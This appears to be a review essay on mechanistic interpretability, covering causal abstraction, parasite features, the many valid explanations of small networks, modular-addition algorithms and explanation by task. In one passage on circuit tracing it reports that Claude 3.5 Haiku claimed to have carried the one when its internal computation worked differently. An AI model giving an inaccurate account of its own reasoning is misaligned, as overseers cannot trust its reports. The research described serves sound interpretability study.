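*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even linear maps aren't safe, contrary to what the dilemma assumes. The paper's thought experiment adds a neuron to a language model that correctly makes verbs agree with singular and plural subjects. The neuron registers the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. Yet a rotation can make gender appear to determine whether the verb is "is" or "are".

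Suppose the neuron's activation, g, is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman". Suppose also that the verb depends on a quantity n, with "are" when n is positive and "is" when n is negative. Both nouns are singular, and n is −0.5 for each. Rotating g and n by 45 degrees gives two new variables, proportional to p = g + n and q = n − g. The last row shows what happens when we swap p.

| Run | g | n | p | q | Verb |
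|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: "man" | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | is |
| Source: "woman" | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | is |
| Base, with p from the source | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | are |

The swap carries half the gender difference into n, which is enough to change the verb. Sutter and colleagues call p a parasite feature. It combines a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output.

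They prove that such an invertible linear map exists whenever a network has two such directions and the inputs cluster tightly enough along the first. Under stricter conditions, a rotation is enough. In 2024, other researchers described a special case, in which the separating direction affects no output. Critics replied that an intervention can use such a direction and still be faithful. The new argument doesn't depend on that dispute, because the separating direction may have a real use elsewhere in the network.

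Real models seem to have suitable pairs of directions. In Pythia-1b, Sutter and colleagues found a map that made the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural. The map was a rotation followed by a linear transformation of just two coordinates. A rotation alone had a weaker effect.

The same type of map also produced a more believable result. It appeared to find the carry in two-digit addition in Llama-3.1 8B, where rotations had failed. But when Sutter and colleagues deleted the two directions that the map had picked out, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting two random directions left it at 99.1%. This isn't conclusive, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. However, the same information about carrying could also be made to shift the model's sums by amounts other than ten, which we wouldn't expect of a real carry.

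They also checked the geometry by moving activations to points all over the two-dimensional plane that the map had found and recording the output at each point. For a real feature, such as the agreement between a singular subject and its verb, each input already lies in the region that produces its output. For the carry, the inputs differed along one diagonal and the outputs changed along the other, as with g and n. A high IIA would not have shown any of this, and a benchmark that ranks methods by IIA would have given the misleading map a high rank.

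Llama could still store a carry variable non-linearly, but this result fits the evidence from Feucht and colleagues that the model adds by another method. One could also limit how much a map may stretch the activations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* does this by using linear maps that can't make any vector longer. Such a limit might block parasites that depend on amplifying a small difference, though probably not those that need only a rotation.

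### Is control enough?

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and still defend their definition of implementation. They think a causal explanation should let us work out what would happen if things were different and how, in principle, to bring it about. Even a contrived map lets us do both, so they are inclined to say that the network implements the algorithm, no matter which class of maps is allowed.

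They compare the theorem to older results on regulators and agents, such as Conant and Ashby's proof that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it. People usually welcome such results because they show that successful behaviour requires a certain internal structure. I think the comparison supports the other side. The older results narrow down what could be inside a system by guaranteeing one structure, but this theorem guarantees every algorithm at once, so it doesn't narrow down the possibilities.

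The control is also less impressive than it sounds. Swapping E1 in the altered equality network produces the predicted answer only because we looked up the answer in a table that we had made with the algorithm. Similarly, a person with a calculator and a light switch can make a lamp show the answer to any yes-or-no question about arithmetic without learning anything about how the lamp works.

Geiger, Harding and Icard would probably agree about the lamp, because they separate implementation from explanation. A system may easily implement an algorithm that doesn't explain its behaviour. They think we usually want to know what a system will do with new inputs or after further training, not just understand one fixed behaviour, and we can't learn that from a map that is foreign to how the system works. If a child solves the equality task with shapes and faces, the three-step algorithm gives us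 reason to expect success with arrows too, but a table of activations for the old inputs doesn't.

They also suggest that the contrived maps are hard to obtain in practice, saying that the experimenters found it strikingly difficult to identify the right interventions and couldn't learn them even with multi-layered reversible networks. This is true of only one of the algorithms tested, the one that copies the first item, for which IIA stayed near 50% with every type of map. RevNets did learn maps for the other equality algorithms, both And-Or algorithms and indirect object identification.

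The one failure also looks like a matter of capacity. A RevNet trained on only 1,000 interventions reached an IIA of over 99% on those same interventions, but with 1.28 million it couldn't get above 55% even on its training data. A bigger RevNet could presumably memorise more interventions.

Learning the maps was not easy, though. For the smallest Pythia model with random weights, the error stayed level for thousands of training steps and then suddenly dropped. The smaller models needed extra numerical precision. When the researchers repeated the experiment on five other training runs of the 410-million-parameter model, one was hard to align even though it had learned the task. This difficulty makes accidental matches less common, but it is a poor basis for a theory because it depends on how much computing power the interpreter has.

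Allowing any map also creates a problem for claims about representation, because Geiger, Harding and Icard tie what a state represents to its causal role. If the altered equality network implements the rival algorithm, it also represents whether the first disc equals the third. They acknowledge that lax maps could admit too many claims about representation, and conclude that causal role alone is not enough when we want to explain how a system will behave in new cases. It seems simpler to say that an unrestricted match is not enough for implementation in the sense most researchers care about, since they want to know which of several algorithms a network runs.

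### When two inputs always agree

A LessWrong post, *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, raises a problem that doesn't depend on complicated maps. A model has two inputs, X1 and X2. A middle variable, X3, copies X1, and the output copies X3, so X2 has no effect on the output. We consider only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), so X1 and X2 are always equal.

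The proposed abstraction is a chain of three variables in which Y2 copies Y1 and Y3 copies Y2. The post matches Y1 with X2, Y2 with X3, and Y3 with the output, although the obvious choice is to match Y1 with X1.

| Case | Model: X2, X3, output | Abstraction: Y1, Y2, Y3 |
|---|---|---|
| Input 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Input 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Input 0, 0, middle variable set to 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
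| Input 1, 0 (outside the range) | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

The two agree for every permitted input and every intervention on the middle variable. So the abstraction is valid, and in it X2 causes the output. The error appears only in the last row, which the definition doesn't cover. Restricting the maps to rotations wouldn't help, because this map only selects variables and leaves their values unchanged.

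One commenter replied that whether an abstraction is valid always depends on the range of inputs. For any valid abstraction, we can construct another model that behaves identically within the range and differently on one further input. The post's author agreed and found this unsurprising, but said the puzzle was that the abstraction misdescribes how the model works even within the range, which the failure on 1, 0 merely reveals.

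Another commenter proposed that explanations should state when they hold, in this case when X1 equals X2. Networks often learn shortcuts that work on typical inputs and fail on unusual ones, and we may want to explain the typical behaviour. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) similarly separates the inputs for which a match holds from those for which it fails. The author answered that such a condition makes the predictions correct without making the explanation good, which seems right. "The output equals X2 whenever X1 equals X2" is true, but anyone who used it to control the output by changing X2 alone would fail.

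Researchers can solve this problem in such a small model by trying the input 1, 0. The definition excludes that input because it covers only states that arise within the permitted range. The same restriction ruled out irrelevant tests of the hand-built equality network. With a large network, researchers may not know which input to try because they may not know which properties of their inputs always occur together.

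*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) describes a similar case in trained networks. Each image shows three handwritten digits in red or green ink, and the task depends on whether digits are 5 or more. In all the images available to the person checking the network, the ink is red exactly when the digit is 5 or more. The checker therefore can't tell which abstraction is correct by observing the network on these images. The intended abstraction mispredicted the outcomes of 52% of a set of simple interventions inside the networks. Testing the candidates against well-chosen interventions can eliminate the wrong ones, but the guarantee holds only if the correct abstraction is among the 64 starting candidates.

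## When several algorithms fit the same network

Researchers who match networks to algorithms usually test a handful of candidates, so they rarely learn how many others would have passed. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that a computer could check every candidate. They wanted to know whether the field's standards of explanation are identifiable, meaning that each standard allows exactly one explanation of a given behaviour. The term is borrowed from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data allow only one setting of its parameters.

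The "where-then-what" strategy finds a circuit first and then interprets its parts. The "what-then-where" strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for places in the network that match the algorithm's variables, as distributed alignment search (DAS) does. Users of the first strategy routinely write about "the circuit" for a behaviour, as if there could be only one.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

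Their main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each.

The first strategy tested every possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network and running what was left. Of these, 85 still computed XOR perfectly. The strategy then searched each of the 85 layer by layer for ways to read every neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. A reading was valid if, for each neuron, a threshold on its activation separated the gate's 0s from its 1s. The 85 circuits had 45,543 valid readings in total, an average of 535.8 each.

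For the second strategy, the researchers picked two algorithms for XOR by hand and tried to match their variables with every possible group of neurons. Both algorithms reached an IIA of 100%, in 159 different ways in total. The maps used here only selected neurons and divided up their activations, whereas the any-map theorem needs very flexible maps to produce rival matches.

### Why the readings conflict

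Two explanations of the same network can both be right if they differ only in their level of detail, like the two descriptions of bubble sort, one of which keeps the passes separate while the other merges them. Méloux and colleagues therefore call explanations incompatible only if they explain the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but name different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. All the readings of a circuit describe it as a set of two-valued gates, one per neuron, so none is a more detailed version of another.

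A second XOR network of the same size shows how the conflicts arise. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one of its circuits. Two neurons in the first hidden layer have their highest activation when both inputs are 0 and their lowest when both are 1. Activations for inputs that differ fall in between, so the cutoff between logical 0 and 1 can go either above or below them.

| Inputs | Activation | Low cut: "not both are 1" | High cut: "neither is 1" |
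|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | high | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | middle | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | low | 0 | 0 |

Half the readings use the low cut for the first neuron and the high cut for the second, and the other half do the reverse. The two halves contradict each other whenever the two inputs differ. A three-valued variable that counts the 1s would cover both kinds of reading, but the search allowed only two values.

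The totals exaggerate the disagreement, because many readings differ only in what a gate would do with a combination of values it never receives. For example, "not both are 1" can't be false while "neither is 1" is true. Merging the readings that give every neuron the same value on every input reduces the 24 to six. The researchers also tested 56 formulas for XOR on this network and found that four matched perfectly, but two of the four differ only in whether they record each intermediate result as true or as false. Still, six conflicting readings of one small circuit show that the standard doesn't single out one reading.

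### Bigger networks and other training

Larger networks had more valid explanations, although they might have had fewer if more of each network had gone unused. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. The first strategy's figures are underestimates because the search skipped circuits that kept most of the network. Among networks with at least one valid explanation, none had exactly one under the first strategy, and fewer than 2% did under the second.

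Changes to training made less difference:

- Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, but the decline stopped at about four gates.
- Training to a much lower error slightly reduced the number of matching algorithms.
- Adding noise to the inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52 to 29, but the number of readings per circuit rose so much that the total went from 107,000 to 285,000.
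- Some networks with random weights happened to compute a gate without any training, and they had several explanations too.

The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They couldn't search the whole network, but its last few layers contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' output. Each can be joined to the complete earlier layers, so the whole network has at least 3,209 valid circuits. This extends the result for circuits to a more realistic task, though one still far simpler than what language models do.

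### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition, which wraps around as on a 12-hour clock, where 7 + 8 = 3, is a richer test case. Networks trained on it often represent each number with a pair of coordinates that place the numbers evenly around a circle.

Neel Nanda and colleagues reported in 2023 that a small transformer used these circles to add angles, a method called the clock algorithm. Each hour on the dial takes up 30 degrees, so adding 7 and 8 means adding 210 and 240 degrees. The sum is 450 degrees, which is a full turn plus 90 degrees, the position of 3. Since the network stores coordinates instead of angles, it has to multiply the coordinates, using identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b.

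Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found evidence of another algorithm in very similar networks. It takes the midpoint of the two points. The midpoint of 7 and 8 lies at 225 degrees, just inside the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 2, which also add up to 3, lies directly opposite, at 45 degrees. Every pair that adds up to 3 has its midpoint on the line through these two positions. The network only has to determine which line the midpoint is closest to, and the regions around the lines divide the disc like slices of pizza. This requires absolute values instead of multiplication, and ReLU units can easily compute absolute values, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

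The weakness of the pizza algorithm is that midpoints of distant numbers lie close to the centre. The numbers 7 and 1 are directly opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre itself. So is the midpoint of 8 and 2, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. If a, b and c are angles, the two algorithms give a possible answer c these scores:

clock: cos(a + b − c)

pizza: |cos((a − b)/2)| × cos(a + b − c)

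| Sum | Angles | Direction of midpoint | Clock's score for the right answer | Pizza's score for the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 8 = 3 | 210°, 240° | 225° | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 5 = 3 | 300°, 150° | 225° | 1 | 0.26 |
| 7 + 1 = 8 | 210°, 30° | none | 1 | 0 |

A network can compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that two numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another.

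To tell the algorithms apart, Zhong and colleagues compared two transformers that added numbers modulo 59 without mistakes. One had ordinary attention. In the other, attention was constant, so it could only add the two numbers' coordinates together. Three tests separated them:

- They measured how the score for an answer responds to a small change in each number's coordinates. The pizza algorithm adds the coordinates first, so a change to either number has the same effect. In the clock algorithm, the effect of changing one number depends on the other. The two responses had an average similarity of 99% with constant attention and 33% with ordinary attention.
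- They checked whether the score for the right answer depended on the distance between the two numbers, as the pizza formula predicts. It did with constant attention, but much less with ordinary attention.
- They deleted everything except one circle from the constant-attention network. The pizza formula then explained 99% of the variance in its scores, and the clock formula explained 75%. Its accuracy fell to 33%, with the errors concentrated at particular distances.

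"The Clock and the Pizza" concludes that the constant-attention network ran the pizza algorithm and the other network ran the clock algorithm. Further networks trained with intermediate strengths of attention showed a fairly sharp switch from one algorithm to the other. However, only about a third of the paper's one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles at all, and the paper leaves the rest largely unexplained.

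### One algorithm after all?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later argued, in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, that both algorithms are versions of one procedure based on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets us identify an hour on the dial from its remainders after division by 3 and by 4. For 7 + 8, the remainder after division by 3 is 0, so the hour must be 0, 3, 6 or 9. The remainder after division by 4 is 3, so the hour must be 3, 7 or 11. Only 3 is on both lists. Mathematicians call each list a coset.

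The number 59 is prime, so it has no smaller factors to provide such lists. But McCracken and colleagues found that the activation of a typical first-layer neuron is the sum of two waves of the same frequency, one for each input. Such a neuron responds to numbers that are close together when you count round the circle in steps of a certain size. They call this set an approximate coset. Neurons with different frequencies respond to different sets, and the right answer is the number that best fits them all. The researchers proved that the number of frequencies needed for one answer to fit clearly better than the rest grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and then found this growth in clock networks, pizza networks and networks without attention.

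They compare the clock and the pizza to two versions of a search program that store their data differently. At that level of description, the two 2023 interpretations no longer conflict. This kind of reconciliation can be too easy, since any two algorithms for addition become one if we describe them only as "add the numbers". But here the abstract algorithm makes its own predictions. For example, networks trained with a modulus of 66 tended to use frequencies that divide 66, for which the cosets are exact.

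Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the clock described in 2023 doesn't occur in practice. They examined a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published, looking at the inputs to its first layer of neurons after attention. The points for all pairs of numbers formed a filled disc, as midpoints do, rather than the ring they would form if the network had already added the angles. In hundreds of newly trained networks, with ordinary or constant attention, neurons usually responded most strongly when the two numbers were equal or close, which had been taken as a sign of the pizza algorithm.

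A network that receives the two numbers side by side, without adding their coordinates, keeps both positions. Its points form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The disc is a flattened torus, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count all of these networks as variants of one solution.

The disc is good evidence that the "clock" network works more like the pizza algorithm than researchers had thought. The claim that all the networks run the same algorithm is less secure. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recomputed the 2023 measures and found that a network with ordinary attention can score about the same as one with constant attention, but the two groups still differ strongly on the first measure. They also found that some neurons in networks with ordinary attention partly track the sum of the two numbers directly, as the clock algorithm would. Researchers are still studying how trained networks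 use these wave-like features to compute the answer, which is one of two main questions in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026).

### Networks that combine permutations

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of things that combine in pairs according to certain rules. Another is the set of 120 permutations, or rearrangements, of five objects. Making two rearrangements in a row always has the same effect as making some single one. The network receives two permutations and has to output the single permutation with the same combined effect. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), the network trains on 40% of the 14,400 possible pairs. The remaining 8,640 pairs combine the same permutations in new ways, so the network can get them right only by learning the rule for combining permutations.

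In 2023, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues concluded that such networks turn each permutation into a matrix, multiply the two matrices and find the permutation that fits the product. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used exactly the same set-up and reached a different conclusion.

In their reading, for example, a neuron could help determine whether two shuffles of five cards in a row move the first card to position 5. The first shuffle contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 to the neuron if it moves this card to position 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, respectively. The second contributes −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 if the card it moves to position 5 comes from position 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, respectively. If the first shuffle moves the card to position 2 and the second moves the card in position 2 to position 5, the contributions of 2 and −2 cancel. If the positions don't match, the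 sum isn't zero, so the card must end up somewhere else. ReLU sets negative sums to zero, but another neuron with the signs reversed can detect them. There are 25 combinations of starting and final positions, and the network can identify the result by ruling out the wrong ones. The permutations that move a given card to a given position form a coset, so Stander and colleagues call these circuits coset circuits.

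Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both teams had missed. Permutations of four objects can be pictured as rotations and reflections of a tetrahedron that rearrange its four corners. A matrix describes each movement, and the permutations that move a given corner to the same place form a coset. In the networks for five objects, the weights contained sets of points similar to these corners, often five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's input weights have the properties both earlier teams noticed exactly when they come from such a set.

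So both teams had described individual neurons correctly, but neither had explained how the neurons together produce the answer. Chughtai and colleagues didn't show how ReLU units could multiply matrices. The coset interpretation allowed many choices of weights, including some that wouldn't work.

### Judging a reading by what it can prove

Wu and colleagues judged the readings by whether they help to prove that a network is accurate. They wrote programs that take a network's weights and a proposed reading and return a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. The guarantee must hold even if the reading is wrong. A program can always find the exact accuracy by trying every input, but this requires no understanding of the network. A good reading should let a program guarantee a high accuracy in less time.

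The proof has four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the reading exactly.
2. For each pair of permutations, work out by how much the right answer beats every other answer in the idealised network.
3. Work out how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the pairs for which the lead in step 2 is greater than the possible difference in step 3.

In Wu and colleagues' proposed interpretation, the idealised network treats all pairs alike because it is symmetric, so the program needs to run the network only once. The table gives averages for 100 networks trained on permutations of five objects.

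| Method | Guaranteed accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset reading | 0% | not given |
| Reading with sets of points | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The guarantee averaged 50.4%, but it was at least 95% for nearly half of the networks and zero for most of the others. The failed proofs exposed gaps in Wu and colleagues' understanding. When they inspected these networks, they found that many did not fit their interpretation. Some lacked neurons for certain pairs of points, for instance.

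Interventions had been less informative. Stander and colleagues had used causal experiments to support the coset interpretation. Wu and colleagues repeated these experiments on a network for which that interpretation can't be true, and the results again seemed to support it.

A good guarantee is strong evidence that a reading captures how the network gets its answers. A guarantee of zero is much weaker evidence against a reading, because whoever turns the informal reading into a program may do so too cautiously. The method also doesn't show that only one reading fits, since another might support an equally fast proof. But it does rank readings by something other than how well they match the network, which the XOR experiments suggest is necessary.

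McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks trained on any group operation use approximate cosets. They tested only modular addition themselves and relied on work by Stander and colleagues for permutation groups. Since the coset explanation alone couldn't guarantee any accuracy for permutation groups, cosets may be a real feature common to these networks without fully explaining them.

### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

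If one network can have many interpretations, it is hard to tell whether two networks work the same way. Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva propose a way to address this problem in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. We can then ask whether two networks share an interpretation without knowing what it is.

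Their test first makes variants of each network by altering components that play no part in the behaviour under study. These changes should leave the interpretation alone. In each round, the test asks whether a variant of network 1 is more similar to another variant of network 1 than to a variant of network 2, and then asks the same question about network 2. Similarity here means how well a linear map can turn one network's activations into the other's, in both directions. If the networks share an interpretation, a relative should be closer than a stranger only about half the time. With n rounds, and s cases in which the relative was closer, the score is

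congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

Congruity is 0 if relatives are always closer (s = 2n) and 1 if they are closer half the time (s = n). The average can mislead, though. If network 1's variants are all nearly identical and network 2's are very diverse, relatives might always be closer for network 1 and never for network 2, which would also give a congruity of 1.

Sun and Toneva first tried the test on transformers whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10. They made 100 transformers for each algorithm. Congruity was high between transformers with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the score also seems to reflect how different two algorithms are.

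Sun and Toneva then tested models on indirect object identification, for which earlier studies had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and another in Pythia models. Average congruity was 0.73 among GPT-2 models, 0.92 among Pythia models, and 0.13 between the two families. This agrees with the earlier studies and suggests that researchers could study a small Pythia model to learn how a larger one does this task. Two of the smaller Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, which they can't fully explain. The test also depends on circuit discovery, because researchers have to know which components are safe to alter.

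Their theorems relate the similarity of activations to the distance between interpretations. This distance is large if some implementation of one interpretation is far from every implementation of the other. In simplified form, the bounds are

distance ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + d + slack

distance ≥ (d − slack) / (L + 1)

Here d is the dissimilarity of the two networks' activations. Each κ measures how much the implementations of one interpretation can differ from one another, and L measures how sharply activations can change when the circuit changes a little. The slack, which is somewhat larger in the first formula, covers differences between the networks' outputs and other imperfections. By the first bound, similar activations guarantee similar interpretations, but only if both κs are small. A vague interpretation has many different implementations, so its κ is large and the guarantee is weak. If any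 map is allowed, κ is as large as it can be and the bound guarantees nothing. By the second bound, very dissimilar activations rule out equivalent interpretations, unless L or the slack is large.

The result of comparing two networks depends on the standard of similarity. A linear map can flatten the torus found in some modular addition networks into the disc found in others, but no linear map can reverse this. A test that requires linear maps in both directions would count the two shapes as different at the layer where they appear, whereas Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat them as variants of one solution.

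### Should an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues don't insist that an explanation be unique. If an explanation lets people predict and control a network, it may not matter that others exist. Physicists describe the same motions with Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different quantities and make identical predictions. But people seem to want a single coherent account, and conflicting ones can leave them feeling that they haven't understood.

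Requiring a unique explanation seems too strict, because competing explanations sometimes agree on everything anyone would want to know. Two readings of an XOR circuit that differ only on combinations of values that don't normally occur are equally useful unless someone forces the network into such a state. By contrast, only the pizza algorithm, not the clock, implies that a network will be least certain about numbers that lie opposite each other. Someone who wants to know where the network is likely to fail therefore can't accept both. A more reasonable requirement is that all explanations that meet a standard should agree on whatever people want to use them for.

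Researchers can check whether several algorithms fit the same network only if they look for competing explanations, and most stop at the first one that fits. They need to look even if they prefer simpler explanations. Méloux and colleagues found in their experiments that choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different account of what a network does.

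## Explanations without a full match

Most trained networks don't match any short algorithm perfectly, so if understanding a network required a perfect match, people could never understand most of them. One alternative is to accept an algorithm that fits approximately or covers only part of what the network does. Another is to explain why a system built for a certain task had to turn out roughly as it did, without identifying the steps it follows.

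### When an algorithm almost fits

Approximate abstraction relaxes the central condition of causal abstraction by allowing the translated result of an intervention on the network to differ from the algorithm's prediction by a limited amount. Anyone who uses this standard has to choose how to measure the difference, how much weight to give each intervention, and whether to use the average difference or the largest one. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), for instance, measures differences only in the final answer, weights every intervention equally and takes the average.

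Suppose a network does the hierarchical equality task with ten shapes instead of black and white discs. It follows the three-step algorithm, except that the part that holds B2, the judgement on the second pair, registers "same" for a hexagon and a heptagon in either order. The network then gives the wrong answer to 200 of the 10,000 possible inputs. If we swap B2 between runs, the network's output differs from the algorithm's whenever the source ends with one of these two pairs, so the IIA is 98%.

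The algorithm would meet a standard that allows an average error of 5%, but not one based on the largest error, because on some interventions the network gives the opposite answer to the one the algorithm predicts. The average error is enough for someone who wants to know how the network generally works, but someone who relies on the network to tell hexagons from heptagons needs to know the largest error.

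### An error or an exception?

A patched algorithm matches this network perfectly. It sets B2 to 1 if the two shapes are the same or if they are a hexagon and a heptagon. Geiger and colleagues discuss a similar pair of algorithms. By their definition, the network implements the patched algorithm and not the simple one, but they suggest the simple one may explain more.

One reason concerns representation. They say that part of a network represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the network uses that information for its task, and the part could misrepresent the property. According to the simple algorithm, part of the network misrepresents a hexagon and a heptagon as the same, which explains the wrong answer. According to the patched algorithm, the same part correctly represents "the same, or a hexagon and a heptagon", so nothing inside the network has gone wrong.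 If we wrote every deviation into the algorithm like this, the network's ordinary runs would never contain a misrepresentation, and on many philosophical accounts a state that can't misrepresent anything doesn't represent anything.

Another reason is that the simple algorithm may better predict what happens next. If further training treats the network's answer as a mistake, it will tend to remove the exception, and the patched algorithm gives us no reason to expect that. Geiger and colleagues also cite evidence that people and neural networks tend to learn in ways that favour short descriptions. In one experiment they cite, locating an algorithm's variables in a model helped predict its behaviour on variants of a task, such as comparing prices in Turkish lira instead of dollars.

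However, the patched algorithm describes the current network more accurately, including the cases where the network fails, which may matter most. Calling the hexagon case an error also requires a standard from outside the network, because the network handles this pair just as it handles two squares. It is also unclear how many exceptions an algorithm can have before it no longer describes the network. Geiger and colleagues leave the question open, noting that philosophers of science have long disagreed about when an approximation explains better than a more accurate account.

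Knowing why the exception occurs would help. If the network receives almost identical input codes for hexagons and heptagons, the simple algorithm with a blurred input explains the failure, and we should expect confusion between other shapes with similar codes. If the training data contained wrong labels for this pair and the network memorised them, the patch describes something the network learned. We can't distinguish these possibilities from behaviour on the ten shapes, but we might be able to by examining the input codes or testing an eleventh shape.

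Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, offer another way to keep the notion of an error. They argue that symbolic rules, such as those of logic and grammar, describe the problem a mind or network has to solve (Marr's top level), and that the network's own processes only approximate these rules. For example, knowledge of the world distorts how both people and language models judge whether an argument is valid. Their distorted judgements are wrong by the rules of logic, even if neither the people nor the models contain those rules. Similarly, the task makes the hexagon answer an error, whichever algorithm the network runs. This weakens the argument from misrepresentation, though the simple algorithm may still predict better.

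### Many small rules instead of one procedure

A patch is practical when exceptions are rare, but some networks may have no general procedure to patch. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) argued that this was true of arithmetic in several language models. Individual neurons responded to simple numerical patterns, such as a result within a certain range, and made answers that fit the pattern more likely. No single neuron was reliable, but together they accounted for most of the models' correct answers. The paper called this a "bag of heuristics" and contrasted it with both a general algorithm and memorised sums.

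*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) reported something similar. It used circuit tracing, which replaces many of a model's neurons with more interpretable features and then graphs how those features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 along parallel paths. One path estimated the sum at roughly 92, and another computed the sum's last digit, 5, from the last digits 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

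The researchers said that circuit tracing gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these successes captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The published examples are therefore better than the typical result. An attribution graph also explains much less than an algorithm, because it describes a single prompt, while an algorithm for addition covers every sum.

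*Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (Pafla, Larson and colleagues, 2026) objects that features and circuits are simplified stand-ins for a model, and that the concepts in them often come from the person explaining. For example, "the sum is near 92" is a label that researchers gave to a feature. But researchers can test such a label by changing the feature and checking whether the answer changes as the label predicts, so the objection is strongest where nobody has run this test.

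More recent work suggests that some bags of heuristics are more orderly than they first appear. Feucht and colleagues found a cycle of length 10 in Llama-3.1 8B, on which "ends in 5" and "ends in 6" are two values of one variable, so neurons that look like separate heuristics may belong to the same calculation. The approximate cosets in modular addition also seemed to be scattered responses until McCracken and colleagues described how they combine.

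An explanation of such a network lists its parts, when each is active, which answers each supports, and the rule that combines them. Suppose the rough path adds two points to every number from 88 to 97, and the last-digit path adds two points to every number that ends in 5. Then 95 gets four points, while 92 and 85 get two each. If the rough estimate is slightly low and the points go to 83 to 92 instead, the answer becomes 85, which is too low by exactly ten.

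Someone who forgets to carry also gets 85 for 36 + 59. But 42 + 53 needs no carry, so a bad estimate can make that answer wrong while forgetting to carry can't. A person can work this out without knowing anything about the rest of the model. This type of explanation still needs some parts of the network to match some variables, but the match doesn't have to be exact or complete to be useful.

### Explaining a system by what it has to do

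Cao and Yamins propose a way to make a system intelligible without describing its steps. They hold that we understand a system when we know how its behaviour depends on the factors responsible for it and can use this knowledge to reason about changes. Those factors include the system's parts, the task that shaped it, and the materials available to build it. Biologists reason this way when they explain a fin by what swimming requires.

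Their example is the edge detectors in V1, each of which the Gabor model describes with a short formula. In its simplest form, the weight that a neuron gives to a point (x, y) in its patch of the image is

g(x, y) = e^(−(x² + y²)/2) × cos(2πf(x cos θ + y sin θ))

The first factor makes the weights fade with distance from the centre of the patch. The second produces stripes, where f sets how narrow they are and θ sets their angle. We can see without running the model that removing every filter with a certain θ would make it worse at detecting edges at that angle. The formula makes V1 easy to reason about, but it doesn't explain why V1 has such filters.

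Bruno Olshausen and David Field gave a reason in 1996. They trained a one-layer network to transmit natural images accurately with as little activity as possible. In simplified form, training minimised

(image − reconstruction)² + λ × total activity

where λ sets the price of activity. Filters much like Gabor filters emerged, although nobody had built them in. If activity cost nothing, many other sets of filters would transmit the images equally well. So the model explains the filters by a need to save energy and the structure of natural images, even though no short formula describes exactly what the network learned.

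Deep networks trained to recognise objects predict V1 responses better than either the Gabor formula or the sparse-coding network. This suggests that V1 is better understood as the front end of a system that has to recognise objects. But deep networks are harder to reason about, and Cao and Yamins think this is why so many people have the impression that such models explain nothing.

An explanation of this type needs some match between the model and the brain, for which Cao and Yamins use 3M++, but it doesn't need a match to an algorithm. It also answers a different question from an account of a circuit. If we know that CLIP learned to pair images with captions, we might expect it to read words in pictures, but we couldn't have worked out from this alone that the word "phone" on a label would outweigh the apple behind it.

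### When is a feature inevitable?

A task explains a feature only if systems that do the task more or less have to have it. Cao and Yamins describe four possibilities:

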